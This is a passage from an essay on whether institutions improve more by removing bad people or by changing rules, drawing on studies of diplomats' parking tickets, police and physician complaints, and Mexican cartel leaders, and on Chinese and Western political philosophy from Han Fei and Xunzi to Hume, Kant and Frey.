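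### Diplomats and parking tickets

Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared the effects of people and rules in one setting. Diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking tickets because they had diplomatic immunity. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million in fines. The city then gained the power to take away the diplomatic plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets.

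While nobody enforced the fines, diplomats' behaviour varied widely. Kuwait's mission averaged 249 unpaid tickets per diplomat a year and Egypt's 141, while Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had none. Across 149 countries, diplomats from those rated more corrupt in surveys tended to leave more tickets unpaid. Fisman and Miguel estimated that going from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's lowered the number by about 80 percent.

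Once the city could take diplomats' license plates, unpaid tickets fell by more than 98 percent. Kuwait's average dropped to 0.15 per diplomat and Egypt's to 0.33. Some diplomats may have started paying their fines instead of parking legally, but the fall was still about 97 percent when Fisman and Miguel counted paid tickets too. The change applied to every diplomat, so this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, but hardly anything else could plausibly have caused such a large and sudden drop.

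This case strongly supports Meadows's view that a rule can change behaviour without new people. But the years before 2002 are equally strong evidence against the claim that replacing people changes nothing. Some diplomats parked legally then even though they had no legal reason to, and if people like them had held every post, the city would have had almost no problem with diplomats parking illegally.

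However, the differences are between countries, not strictly between individuals. Some governments may have disciplined diplomats who broke the law, in which case the rules of the post differed too. Fisman and Miguel found little sign of this but could not rule it out. Home-country corruption was also only weakly related to tickets per diplomat, with a simple correlation of about 0.18. Diplomats from Colombia and Ecuador had no unpaid tickets, although both countries scored badly on corruption.

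The post also seems to have changed the people in it. Diplomats collected more tickets the longer they stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was largest among those from less corrupt countries, who had started with very few. Fisman and Miguel say that tickets rose by 8.4 percent with each extra month. However, their regression uses the logarithm of months, which implies a rise of about 6 percent each time the length of stay doubles. At that rate, diplomats would adopt the local habit much more slowly, and Norwegians would come nowhere near the number of tickets that Kuwaitis collected.

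### Whether rules shrink the person effect

| Study | Post | Difference made by the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Olken | National leader | 1.5 points of growth a year per standard deviation |
| Berry and Fowler | National leader | 24 percent of variation in growth |
| Berry and Fowler | American mayor | None detected |
| Fenizia | Manager of a social security office | 10 percent of output per worker per standard deviation |
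| Best and colleagues | Procurement official | About a fifth of variation in prices |
| Fisman and Miguel | Diplomat, before penalties | About five times as many tickets at Nigeria's level of corruption as at Norway's |

Ranking these effects by size would be a mistake, because they concern different things. The share of variation that one factor explains also depends on how much the other factors vary. The same official, for example, would account for a larger share of price differences in a country where fuel costs and delivery distances were more uniform.

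Meadows argues that information, incentives and constraints make the holders of a post act alike. If so, who holds the post should matter less where constraints are tighter. The results for national leaders mostly fit this prediction. Leaders mattered most where no party or parliament could stop them, as the coalition theory also implies.

Berry and Fowler offer another explanation: democracies may choose leaders of more similar quality. Both explanations predict the same growth figures, but they differ on how much damage a reckless leader could do after winning an election. If constraints explain the figures, the damage would be limited. If selection explains them, the damage could be severe, and growth looks steady only because such leaders seldom win.

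The Russian officials fit Meadows's expectation less well. They all worked under the same federal law and had the same main task, to pay the lowest possible price, yet they got very different prices. The law fixed the steps of an auction but left important choices open, and the better buyers set lower maximum prices and attracted more bidders. Basketball coaches are a more extreme case, since they all follow one rulebook and still have some of the largest effects Berry and Fowler found. Having many rules does little to make people's results alike if the rules don't cover the decisions that matter.

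A rule that does affect those decisions can narrow the gap. If the least effective Russian officials pay 120 roubles for an item and the most effective pay 90, savings of 12 and 0.7 percent under the preference for domestic goods would lower those prices to about 106 and 89 roubles. The difference would fall from 30 roubles to about 16.

For the diplomats, the answer depends on how one measures the gap. If one diplomat leaves 50 tickets unpaid a year and another leaves 10, and both cut back by 98 percent, they leave 1 and 0.2. The first still leaves five times as many, but the difference has fallen from 40 tickets to less than one. A shopkeeper with a blocked entrance would care about the number of tickets rather than the ratio. Fisman and Miguel found no clear change in the proportional gap between more and less corrupt countries, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly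 large one.

Constraints also limit good leaders. Jones and Olken suggest that democratic institutions might have prevented the policies of Samora Machel in Mozambique, where the economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year during his rule. They add that the same institutions might have held back Deng Xiaoping.

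## Removing the worst offenders: police officers, doctors and crime bosses

Replacing one typical person with another seldom changes average results. Removing the people who do the most harm should achieve more, because their successors are likely to be better. The gain depends on how much harm the worst offenders would have gone on to do and on who replaces them.

### The arithmetic of removal

Imagine a police force of 1,000 officers that receives 1,000 complaints a year. The 100 officers with the most complaints account for 300 of them, or three each, and the other 900 average 0.78 each. The gain from replacing the worst 100 is

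complaints avoided = k × (w − r)

where k is the number of officers replaced, w is the number of complaints each would have received by staying, and r is the number each replacement receives. If the worst 100 would have got three complaints each again, and their replacements are like the other 900, the force avoids 100 × (3 − 0.78) = 222 complaints, or 22 percent. It doesn't avoid all 300, because the newcomers receive complaints too.

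The figure of 222 is too high if past complaints partly reflect luck. If 1,000 complaints fell at random on 1,000 equally well-behaved officers, about 368 would get none, 368 would get one, 184 two, 61 three and 19 four or more. The 100 officers with the most complaints would have about 300 between them, as in the example, so a force with these figures may have no bad officers.

Complaints against an officer may also reflect the assignment. Anyone working nights in a violent district might receive as many, and a replacement would work the same shift. Newcomers may pick up habits from the colleagues who train them. The table shows how quickly the gain from removal shrinks.

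| Assumption | Complaints avoided, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The worst 100 would get 300 complaints again | 222 |
| Newcomers adopt half of the difference between their predecessors and everyone else | 111 |
| The worst 100 would get only 150 next year, and the others 850 | 56 |
| Both of the last two | 28 |
| The complaints were pure chance | 0 |

### Complaints against Chicago police

Earlier research on American police often attributed half of all known misconduct to 2 percent of officers. If that figure is taken at face value, a force could avoid 49 of every 100 complaints by replacing those officers. Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, tested this prediction with records from Chicago.

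Chalfin and Kaplan first compared the real distribution of complaints with a random one. Between 2012 and 2017, 11,283 Chicago officers received 2,566 complaints about the use of force. The top 2 percent of officers accounted for 26 percent of these complaints and were about 17 times as likely as other officers to receive one. But when Chalfin and Kaplan assigned the same number of complaints at random, the top 2 percent still received 18 percent of them and were 11 times as likely to have one. Most of the apparent concentration arose because there were few complaints and many officers.

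Figures that politicians use have the same problem. A brief from the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, which favours holding "bad apples" to account, cites a finding that 14 percent of officers in eight cities accounted for essentially all complaints of improper force. If a police department receives 14 such complaints per 100 officers, and each names one officer, at most 14 percent of officers can account for them, however evenly the complaints are spread.

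Chalfin and Kaplan then asked what a police chief could have achieved without knowing the future. They took officers hired between 2000 and 2007, ranked them by complaints in their first 18 months, and simulated replacing the worst tenth with officers from the middle of the ranking. This reduced force complaints over the next ten years by 6 percent in the simulation, while replacing the worst 2 percent reduced them by 2 percent. Even the 6 percent reduction would require far more dismissals than usual. Chicago dismissed fewer than 0.2 percent of its officers a year, and at that rate removing a tenth would have taken more than fifty years.

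Early complaints helped predict later ones. Of the officers in the top 2 percent for force complaints during probation, 18 percent were in the top 2 percent over the following decade, about nine times the share expected by chance. But the differences between officers were modest. Those around the 90th percentile during probation later received an average of 2.76 complaints in ten years, compared with 1.67 for the median officer.

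Freethink's *It’s not enough to remove "bad apples" from police forces* reports that the reduction rises to 16 percent if the chief ranks officers on a longer record, their first five years. By then, however, the worst officers have done five years of harm, and they are harder to dismiss after probation.

These estimates could be too high or too low. Chalfin and Kaplan could not see which duties officers had, so some of the persistence they found may come from the assignments, which replacements would inherit. But many people never complain, and this makes bad officers harder to identify. A force with better records might do better than 6 percent.

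The most serious harm may also be concentrated among fewer officers than complaints are. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, the 1 percent of Chicago officers with the most civilian allegations generated almost five times as many payouts in civil rights lawsuits. Replacing those 120 officers with average ones would have saved the city over $6 million between 2009 and 2014, or about $50,000 per officer. Most officers below the top tenth or so differed little from those with no allegations. Removing a very small group can therefore be well worth doing, even though it wouldn't prevent most complaints.

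### Biased speeding tickets in Florida

In Florida, a driver caught at 10 miles an hour over the limit pays about $75 more than one caught at 9 over. Highway patrol officers often write down 9 when the driver was going faster. Goncalves and Mello (2018), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, used this habit to measure the bias of individual officers. About a third of the officers almost never gave the discount, so their tickets recorded drivers' real speeds. Using those tickets as a baseline, Goncalves and Mello could test whether each of the other officers treated white and minority drivers differently at the same speed.

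In *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (Econofact, 2021), a summary of their own research, Goncalves and Mello report that 34 percent of white drivers' tickets were for exactly 9 miles an hour over the limit, compared with 25 percent of Black and Hispanic drivers' tickets. Minority drivers were going only about one mile an hour faster on average. In the published paper, Goncalves and Mello (2021) estimated that 42 percent of officers discriminated, which is far more than a few individuals but still a minority.

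Goncalves and Mello then simulated several policies in the 2018 version. The table gives the reduction in the statewide gap between white and minority drivers.

| Policy | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| Remove the 5 percent of officers most biased against minorities | under 4 percent |
| Raise the share of women from 8 to 18 percent | 7.5 percent |
| Raise the share of minority officers from 35 to 45 percent | 13.5 percent |
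| Send the least biased officers to counties with the most minority drivers | 11 percent |
| Send the most lenient officers to those counties | 86 percent |

Removing the most biased officers did little partly because those officers were also unusually lenient. They gave fewer discounts to minority drivers than to white drivers, but their replacements gave fewer discounts to everyone. As a result, drivers of all races paid more in the simulation.

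In the last row, moving the same officers to different places nearly closes the gap, but it doesn't make any officer fairer. A minority driver stopped by a biased officer would still have a worse chance of leniency than a white driver stopped by the same officer at the same speed. The gap narrows because minority drivers meet officers who are more lenient with everyone. Whether that solves the problem depends on whether the harm is the difference in fines or the unequal treatment. Goncalves and Mello also warn that officers may behave differently in a new county, and that more leniency may lead to more speeding.

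A department would also struggle to identify which officers to dismiss. When Goncalves and Mello judged officers on their first 100 tickets, which took the typical officer a little over a year to write, they flagged a quarter of the force as biased. About a third of those flagged did not show bias over their whole record, and the early test missed more than half of the officers whose whole record did show bias. Some officers seem to have changed with experience, so a larger early sample wouldn't remove all the errors.

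### Different officers on the same beat

Officers can differ in their behaviour even if removing the worst of them brings only small gains. *The role of officer race and gender in police-civilian interactions in Chicago* (Ba, Knox and colleagues, 2021) compared nearly 7,000 officers over 2.9 million shifts between 2012 and 2015. It compared officers only with others who worked the same beat at the same time of day, on the same day of the week, in the same month. This comes close to holding the post constant, which Chalfin and Kaplan could not do.

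Over 100 shifts, Black officers made about 15 fewer stops and two fewer arrests, and used force 0.1 fewer times, than white officers in the same assignments. These differences equal 29, 21 and 32 percent of the white officers' averages. Women used force less often than men, a difference equal to 28 percent of the male average. The gap between Black and white officers was widest for discretionary work, such as stopping people for "suspicious behavior", and much smaller for arrests for violent crime.

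So the person in the post matters a good deal, even among officers with the same training and superiors. But a large change takes many replacements. If Chicago had replaced a tenth of its white officers with Black officers who behaved like those already in the force, the use of force would have fallen by about 3 percent across all the shifts white officers had worked before the change.

Ba and colleagues caution against using their figures to predict the effects of new hiring, because future recruits may differ from present officers and the department may send them to different places. The records also don't show whether a given stop or use of force was justified, so less force does not necessarily mean less misconduct. They do show that officers in the same assignment have a lot of discretion, and that some use it much more harshly than others.

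### Whether misconduct spreads

The calculations so far assume that each officer's behaviour is independent of their colleagues'. If bad officers corrupt their colleagues, removing one helps more than that officer's own record implies.

PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* describes research by the behavioural economists Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart on about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police from 2011 to 2014. They followed people who moved between groups to see whether misconduct allegations rose after someone with a record arrived. Adding one such person to a group of ten raised a colleague's chance of misconduct over the next three months by nearly 8 percent. Misconduct also fell when the number of such colleagues decreased.

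Suppose the worst 100 officers in the imaginary force of 1,000 raised complaints against everyone else by 8 percent. Replacing them would then avoid about 280 complaints instead of 222. The extra reduction is useful, but the total gain is still modest. The London result has a clearer implication for transfers, which police forces often use instead of dismissal. Moving an offender to another station keeps that officer's misconduct in the force and lets the officer influence new colleagues.

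Simpson and Kirk (2022), in *Is Police Misconduct Contagious?*, found no evidence that misconduct spread between officers in Dallas. They used more than a million emergency calls to work out which of 3,475 officers had attended incidents together. Officers who had worked alongside disciplined colleagues were no more likely to be disciplined later. An officer's own past misconduct and the neighbourhood they patrolled were better predictors.

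Both findings may be right, because misconduct could spread through lasting relationships but not through brief ones. The London study treated people who shared a line manager as peers, and they may have worked together for months. The Dallas officers may have met for an hour at the scene of a burglary. The Dallas study also counted only misconduct that led to formal discipline, whereas the London study counted allegations.

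### Doctors with repeated claims

Doctors' records show a stronger concentration than police records do. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (2016), by David Studdert and colleagues, examined 66,426 malpractice claims paid in the United States over ten years. About 1 percent of all physicians accounted for 32 percent of the claims. If every physician had faced the same risk, the 1 percent with the most claims would have accounted for about a sixth of the total.

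*Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) found something similar in Australia, where 3 percent of doctors accounted for 49 percent of patients' complaints over a decade. Past complaints predicted new ones well. A doctor named in a third complaint had a 57 percent chance of another within two years, and after a fifth complaint the chance was 79 percent. Of doctors with ten or more complaints, 97 percent received another within a year.

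A doctor's record, like a police officer's, partly reflects the kind of work they do, which weakens the case for removal based on these figures. Neurosurgeons in the American study had four times the risk of psychiatrists, and Australian plastic surgeons had twice the risk of general practitioners. Some doctors may also attract claims because they accept riskier patients, as Boodman (2016) reported for the health news site STAT. Studdert conceded this, but thought it could not explain the whole pattern and that poor care was the obvious candidate. If a hospital dismisses a surgeon who takes the hardest cases, another surgeon must take them or those patients go without surgery.

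The Australian data also counted complaints, not findings of fault. About 23 percent of the complaints concerned communication, such as a doctor's manner or the information given. A doctor with many complaints may need training in how to talk to patients, which should come before dismissal.

In *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023) counted paid claims against nearly 882,000 American physicians in 2009–2013 and again in 2014–2018. Their figures can be used to estimate what removing the worst offenders could achieve.

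| Claims in 2009–2013 | Physicians | Share with a claim in 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 841,961 | 3.3 percent |
| 1 | 34,512 | 12.4 percent |
| 2 | 4,189 | 22.4 percent |
| 3 or more | 1,214 | 37.0 percent |

Past claims against a physician clearly predict future claims. In the second period, 883 physicians had three or more claims, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The pattern also held in Illinois when Hyman and colleagues looked separately at high-risk and low-risk specialties, so specialty doesn't explain it.

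But suppose regulators had removed every physician with two or more claims at the end of 2013. Those 5,403 people, 0.6 percent of the profession, accounted for 27 percent of the claims in the first period but only 5 to 8 percent in the second. Average replacements would have had some claims too, so the removals would have prevented roughly 4 to 7 percent of the later claims. Some of the 5,403 may have retired or already lost their licences, which would make the figure for those still practising somewhat higher. About four-fifths of the later claims were against physicians who had none in the first period.

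This is very similar to the result for Chicago's police. Harm looks concentrated in hindsight because a list of the worst offenders includes both the dangerous and the unlucky. Hyman and colleagues recommend voluntary training after a single claim and stronger measures after two or more. That seems sensible, since training does far less harm than dismissal if a doctor was merely unlucky, and is less likely to encourage others to hide their mistakes.

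### Apples, cases and barrels

Complaint records can't show whether bad conduct comes from the person or the workplace, because each officer or doctor brings personal traits to a particular workplace. Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño compared the two influences in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), a meta-analysis that combined the statistics from more than 30 years of studies on unethical choices at work. The apples are people's traits, the cases are the moral issues they face, and the barrels are their organisations.

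Characteristics of the person, the act and the organisation all predicted unethical choices. People who were willing to manipulate others, who thought morality was relative, or who believed that outside forces controlled their lives made unethical choices more often. Age and sex predicted much less. People behaved better when an act would clearly cause serious harm and when those around them agreed it was wrong. They also behaved better in organisations with a strong ethical culture, and worse in those where everyone looked after themselves.

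The finding about codes of conduct is the most relevant to Meadows's argument. Once Kish-Gephart and colleagues allowed for other features of the workplace, having a code made no detectable difference, but enforcing it did. Writing a rule that nobody applies seems to be a poor way to redesign a system, as it was for the villagers of Aruwimi after 1908.

The meta-analysis doesn't support blaming unethical behaviour entirely on the workplace or relying on better hiring to prevent it. Most of the correlations were modest. A trait that correlates with unethical choices at 0.3, for example, accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in them, so an employer who rejected applicants on that basis would turn away many honest people and still hire some dishonest ones. Many of the original studies also asked people what they would do in an imaginary case. Employees usually described their own workplace,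 so some may have exaggerated its corruption to excuse their own behaviour.

### Drug bosses in Mexico

The arithmetic works only if a replacement does less harm than the person removed. That may not be true in organised crime, because smuggling routes are lucrative and whoever wants to control one may have to fight for it.

In late 2006, the Mexican government began a military crackdown on drug-trafficking groups. In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015), the economist Melissa Dell compared towns where the president's party narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. Mayors from that party were more likely to support the crackdown. Such close results are almost a matter of luck, so the two groups of towns should otherwise have been alike.

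Drug-related killings rose substantially in the towns where the president's party won. Dell's evidence suggests that the crackdowns weakened the traffickers in charge and that rivals then tried to seize their territory. Traffickers also moved their shipments to other routes, and violence increased there too. This is policy resistance much as Meadows described it. It also fits awkwardly with her claim about replacement, because changing the mayor had a large effect, though not the one voters wanted.

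In *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (2015), Gabriela Calderón and colleagues studied the removal of leaders by comparing places where the government had captured or killed a trafficker with similar places where it hadn't. For some comparisons, they built an artificial match by combining data from several places whose past violence had followed the same path.

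Removing a top leader increased killings among traffickers, mostly in the first six months. It also increased homicides in the rest of the population, and that effect lasted longer. One plausible reason is that a strong boss keeps local gunmen from robbing and extorting people at will. Removing lieutenants seemed to increase violence only along important transport routes, where there was more to fight over.

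Neither study shows that governments should leave crime bosses alone. The government didn't choose its targets at random, and it may have captured leaders when their groups were already splitting. A few years of data also don't show what happens in the long run. The result also depends on which harm one has in mind, since some harms depend more on the leader than others. After Colombian police killed the trafficker Pablo Escobar in 1993, his bombing campaign against the state ended, but rivals in Cali took over much of the cocaine trade.

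### Venezuela after Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, who had ruled Venezuela since 2013, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Her brother stayed on as head of the National Assembly, and Diosdado Cabello, one of the most powerful men in the old government, remained interior minister.

Over the next two months the government changed some important policies. It released hundreds of political prisoners, and the assembly passed an amnesty law and gave private companies a larger role in the oil industry. But the same party still controlled the assembly, the courts and the security forces, and the government had set no date for a presidential election.

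Maduro's successor, Rodríguez, had served him for years and came from the same small coalition, so his removal alone may not explain these changes. The more obvious difference was in the constraints on the post. The United States had taken control of Venezuela's oil sales, and Donald Trump had publicly threatened Rodríguez with a worse fate than Maduro's if she did not cooperate. Maduro might have made some of the same concessions under that pressure, or might have refused. We can't tell which from one case, but the early months fit the view that a ruler's policies depend heavily on whom the ruler has to satisfy.

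### When removal works

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered about 250 of his patients, according to a public inquiry. The killings stopped with his arrest in 1998. No rival was waiting to continue them, nothing in the job encouraged them, and almost any other doctor would have been far better. In the formula, w was enormous and r was practically zero.

Few offenders are like Shipman, but his case shows two conditions for removal to work well. First, the harm must come more from the person than from the post, so that it would continue if they stayed but stop if somebody else took over. The police and medical records suggest that this is true of a small group at the extreme, but much less true of the worst tenth as a whole. Second, a successor must not stand to gain from doing the same thing, which rules out most drug bosses.

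Someone also has to identify the offender in time. A court fined Shipman in 1976 for forging prescriptions for his own use, and the medical regulator let him keep practising. Dismissing everyone with a similar offence would have saved his later victims, but it would have ended the careers of many doctors who were addicted but not dangerous.

Removal also has to last. Simpson and Kirk cite a Washington Post report that large American police departments dismissed nearly 1,900 officers for misconduct over a decade and later had to take hundreds of them back after police unions fought the dismissals. They also cite research showing that about 3 percent of police in Florida had been fired by another agency.

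When these conditions hold, dismissal may also improve colleagues' behaviour, because they see that misconduct has consequences. Chalfin and Kaplan left this effect out of their 6 percent estimate and thought it could be far larger than the direct effect. If so, the benefit comes mainly from a rule that everyone expects the department to enforce, which Meadows would count as a change in structure.

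Removing an offender also does not fix the weakness that person exploited. Shipman could hide his murders because he certified many of his patients' deaths himself. It took England and Wales until 2024, 26 years after his arrest, to require an independent review of every death not investigated by a coroner.

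## Good laws or good people: an old argument and its modern experiments

An independent check on death certificates would have hampered Harold Shipman even if nobody had suspected him. Rules like this are attractive because honest people are hard to recognise. But someone has to carry out the check, and a careless reviewer might have passed Shipman's certificates. Philosophers have argued since at least the third century BCE about whether good government depends more on the rules or on the people who apply them. Meadows's claim about replacing bad actors belongs to this argument, parts of which economists have recently tested.

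### Han Fei's case for rules

Han Fei, who died in 233 BCE, belonged to the ruling family of one of the Chinese states then fighting for supremacy. He wanted government to run on *fa*, a word that translators often render as "law". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* explains, it also covered other impersonal standards, such as rules for promoting officials. His argument runs roughly as follows:

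1. Nearly everyone pursues their own interest, and education will not change this.
2. The state has hundreds of offices but no more than ten honest men to fill them.
3. Rulers inherit their thrones, so most of them are mediocre.
4. A government that depends on virtue will therefore usually fail.
5. Clear rules, with reliable rewards and punishments, can make selfish officials useful even under a mediocre ruler.

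Han Fei thought that great sages and monstrous tyrants each appeared about once in a thousand generations. He concluded that a state relying on sages would have a thousand generations of disorder for each one of order, while a state relying on law would have the opposite, since only a tyrant could ruin it.

The last step is the weakest. Han Fei relied on the ruler to check that officials follow the rules, yet he expected the ruler to be mediocre and surrounded by scheming ministers. He also told rulers not to trust their own abilities. His aim was a rich state with a strong army, so a system could succeed by his standards and still do great harm.

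### Knaves, ambition and devils

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), David Hume defended the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave" who cares only about his private interest. He thought this assumption was sound in politics, though false of most people, because honour restrains individuals much better than groups. Members of a party can count on its approval for whatever helps the party. If self-interest sways most of an assembly, the whole assembly acts as if it had no honest members.

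Suppose 101 members vote independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of following private interest. The chance that a majority does so is about 98 percent, even though about 40 members usually vote for the public good. But if each member's chance is 40 percent, the chance of a self-interested majority falls to about 2 percent. Majority voting can therefore make a self-interested result less likely as well as more likely. Hume's conclusion depends on his claim that self-interest will "always" influence the majority.

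Hume's own example also relies partly on good people. He thought the House of Commons could have taken over the whole government, but that the Crown restrained it by offering individual members well-paid offices, with help from "the honest and disinterested part of the house". He also conceded that the balance depended on the monarch, because the same power could be too great in one person's hands and too small in another's. This fits the later finding that who rules matters more for economic growth in autocracies than in democracies.

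Alexander Hamilton borrowed Hume's maxim, and his ally James Madison applied similar reasoning to the proposed American constitution in *The Federalist No. 51* (1788). Madison expected each branch of government to try to take power from the others, so he wanted the constitution to give the people in each branch both the means and a personal motive to resist. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who wants to stay powerful will defend the Senate, whatever he thinks of the public good. This is a balancing loop driven by the incentives of the office. It fails if a senator's career depends more on the president's party than on the Senate.

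Madison relied on good people as well as checks. Teaching American History's *Federalist No. 51* notes that in an earlier essay he had hoped voters in a large republic would choose public-spirited representatives. In *The Federalist No. 55* he wrote that republican government needs good qualities in people more than any other form does.

Immanuel Kant went further in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that the problem of organising a state could be solved "even for a race of devils", provided they were intelligent, and so rejected the view that a republic would need a nation of angels. Each devil wants laws that protect him and secretly wants to be exempt from them. A good constitution sets these selfish aims against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. Kant added that good morals come from a good constitution,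 not the other way round.

But the judges would be devils too. Suppose a judge can sell a verdict for 1,000 coins and would pay a fine of 5,000 if caught. He will take the bribe unless the chance of being caught is above 20 percent. The devil who investigates him can also take a bribe, and so can the devil who investigates the investigator. Rival investigators help only if they don't agree to share the money. Even a few honest people in the right posts would make such a system far cheaper to run.

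### Xunzi and Aristotle on character

Xunzi, reputedly Han Fei's teacher, gave the credit for good government to people. Tiwald (2019), in *On the View that People and Not Institutions Bear Primary Credit*, translates his best-known line as "There are people who create order; there are no rules that create order." Xunzi's reasoning can also be put in steps:

1. Rules don't apply themselves.
2. Even a complete set of rules leaves choices open, and rules sometimes conflict or fail to fit new circumstances.
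3. Only people who understand what the rules are for can handle such cases well.
4. This understanding requires good character, which is harder to acquire than a set of rules.
5. Good people therefore deserve most of the credit for good government.

Xunzi compared governing to archery. The rules of the legendary archer Yi had survived, he observed, but not every age had someone who could shoot like him. Tiwald adds an example from running a university department. The rules for scheduling courses could fill a volume, yet a schedule could obey them all and still keep hundreds of students from graduating on time.

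Later Confucians thought recent history supported Xunzi. Between 1069 and 1076 the minister Wang Anshi had changed many of China's laws, and the philosopher Zhu Xi (1130–1200) complained that this had only produced new defects, because the officials were as selfish as before. According to Tiwald, thinkers in this tradition held that reforming people is much harder than reforming rules, and that once the rules are decent, improving them further achieves little unless the officials improve too.

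Neither claim implies that rules are unimportant. Hu Hong, another Confucian, compared rules to a boat and officials to its steersman, and said that no amount of skill would get a broken boat across a river. Zhu designed a system of community granaries to relieve famine, then warned that it would fail without honest and compassionate people to run it.

The fifth step doesn't follow directly from the fourth. We may have reason to admire good character more because it is harder to produce than good rules, but a reformer with limited time could reasonably conclude from the same difficulty that it is better to start with the rules. Han Fei drew roughly that conclusion from the shortage of honest men.

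Aristotle thought that good laws and good character depend on each other. In the *Politics* he argued that people obey laws mainly from habit, which takes time to form, so frequent changes weaken the law. Even the best laws are of little use if nobody has trained the young to live by them. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he said that lawmakers make citizens good by giving them good habits. If this is right, a new rule may take a generation to show its full effect.

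### Huang Zongxi's reversal

The Confucian Huang Zongxi (1610–1695) had good reason to distrust rulers. His father died in prison after opposing a powerful court eunuch, and Huang spent years fighting the Manchu conquest of China. In *Waiting for the Dawn*, finished in 1663, he reversed Xunzi's line and argued that good rules must come first, because even able people cannot create order without them.

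Huang thought that China's emperors had made laws to protect their families' property. There were so many laws, written with such suspicion, that capable officials did only what the letter of the law required. This argument uses Xunzi's own point against him, because the good judgement that fills gaps in the rules disappears when the rules are written as if everyone were a thief.

Huang wanted a stronger prime minister and an emperor who would sit like a student while scholars debated public affairs. He also proposed that minor officials serve in rotation, so that they would leave before building up much private influence. Tiwald points out that Xunzi could have accepted some of these reforms, since they were partly meant to produce better rulers. Rotation is a clearer disagreement, because Huang expected it to reduce corruption without improving anyone's character. *Huang Zongxi as a Republican*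 (2018) presents Huang as an advocate of limited government built on laws.

### The premise that divides them

Xunzi and Han Fei both thought people were selfish by nature, but they disagreed about whether training could produce enough good officials to govern well. Xunzi believed it could, and Han Fei did not. The historical record mostly supports Han Fei on this point. Tiwald and Reid, in *Meritocracy and the Tests of Virtue in Greek and Confucian Political Thought*, find serious faults in the vast majority of schemes for selecting virtuous officials, because character is hard to judge even in people one knows.

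The deeper disagreement is about whether better rules can replace good judgement once the existing rules are tolerable. Tiwald gives the example of a trial in which each side has a lawyer whose job is to win. The contest is supposed to produce some of the fairness that would otherwise depend on a wise judge. In another example, three people invent the rules of a game they are about to play, and what they propose depends on how the rules will be chosen. If they must all agree, they have a reason to propose fair rules. If a coin toss decides whose rules they use, each has a reason to propose rules that favour themselves.

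Modern cases support both sides. In New York, a new penalty stopped nearly all illegal parking by diplomats, even though the diplomats were the same. Russian officials working under the same procurement law paid very different prices for the same goods. A law can easily define legal parking, but it cannot list everything a good buyer does. Rules probably replace judgement best where they can describe nearly all of what a good official would do.

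Tiwald admits that the Confucian claim is hard to test. If a new rule improves government without better officials, Xunzi's followers can always reply that the old rule was not yet decent. Meadows's claim has the same problem if any improvement in how people decide counts as a change of structure.

### When rules for knaves make knaves

In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), the Swiss economist Bruno Frey argued that the checks Hume's maxim calls for can do harm even when officials are honest, because rules that treat people as untrustworthy can weaken their wish to do the right thing. Economists call this crowding out, meaning that a payment or penalty weakens a moral motive.

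The effect can be written as a simple condition. Suppose guilt deters someone as much as a loss of g, and a new penalty p reduces that guilt to h. The penalty improves behaviour only if

p > g − h

A penalty of 10 that lowers guilt from 25 to 5 reduces the total deterrent from 25 to 15. A penalty of 40 with the same effect on guilt raises the total to 45. Crowding out therefore always makes a penalty less effective than it looks, but the penalty backfires only if guilt falls by more than the penalty adds.

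Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee had already found an example in 1993, when they asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. Fifty-one percent said yes, but only 25 percent did when told that the government would pay each resident a substantial sum every year. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found no sign that support fell because the offer made the site seem more dangerous. This was a survey, though, so nobody had to turn down real money.

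The economist Samuel Bowles gives another example in *The Moral Economy* (2016). In December 2001 Boston's fire department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as the year before. Over the next year they took 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Resentment probably explains some of this, since the department also cancelled their holiday bonuses.

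The philosopher Philip Pettit accepted the objection to knave-proof rules but still saw a role for penalties. In *Republicanism* (1997) he advised designing rules first for people who would usually comply. A government should begin by screening who gets a post and which options they have. It should then prefer sanctions that honest people find reasonable, such as public esteem, and reserve heavy penalties for the occasional knave. A tax office that works this way sends a polite query about a missing receipt and opens a criminal investigation only after repeated lies.

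### The day-care centres in Haifa

The most famous evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, began to charge 10 shekels (a little under $3) for each child collected more than ten minutes late.

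Late arrivals at those six centres rose from about eight a week per centre to nearly twenty. There was no such increase at the other four centres. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine, and late arrivals stayed at roughly the higher level until the study ended four weeks later.

The usual explanation is that the fine turned lateness from an imposition on the teacher into a service with a price. Parents who had felt guilty about being late now felt they had paid for it. In the formula above, p was smaller than the loss of guilt.

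But lateness didn't increase further after the fine ended, though it should have if the fine had destroyed the guilt and still deterred a few parents. Perhaps the fine was too small to deter anyone, or a little of the guilt came back.

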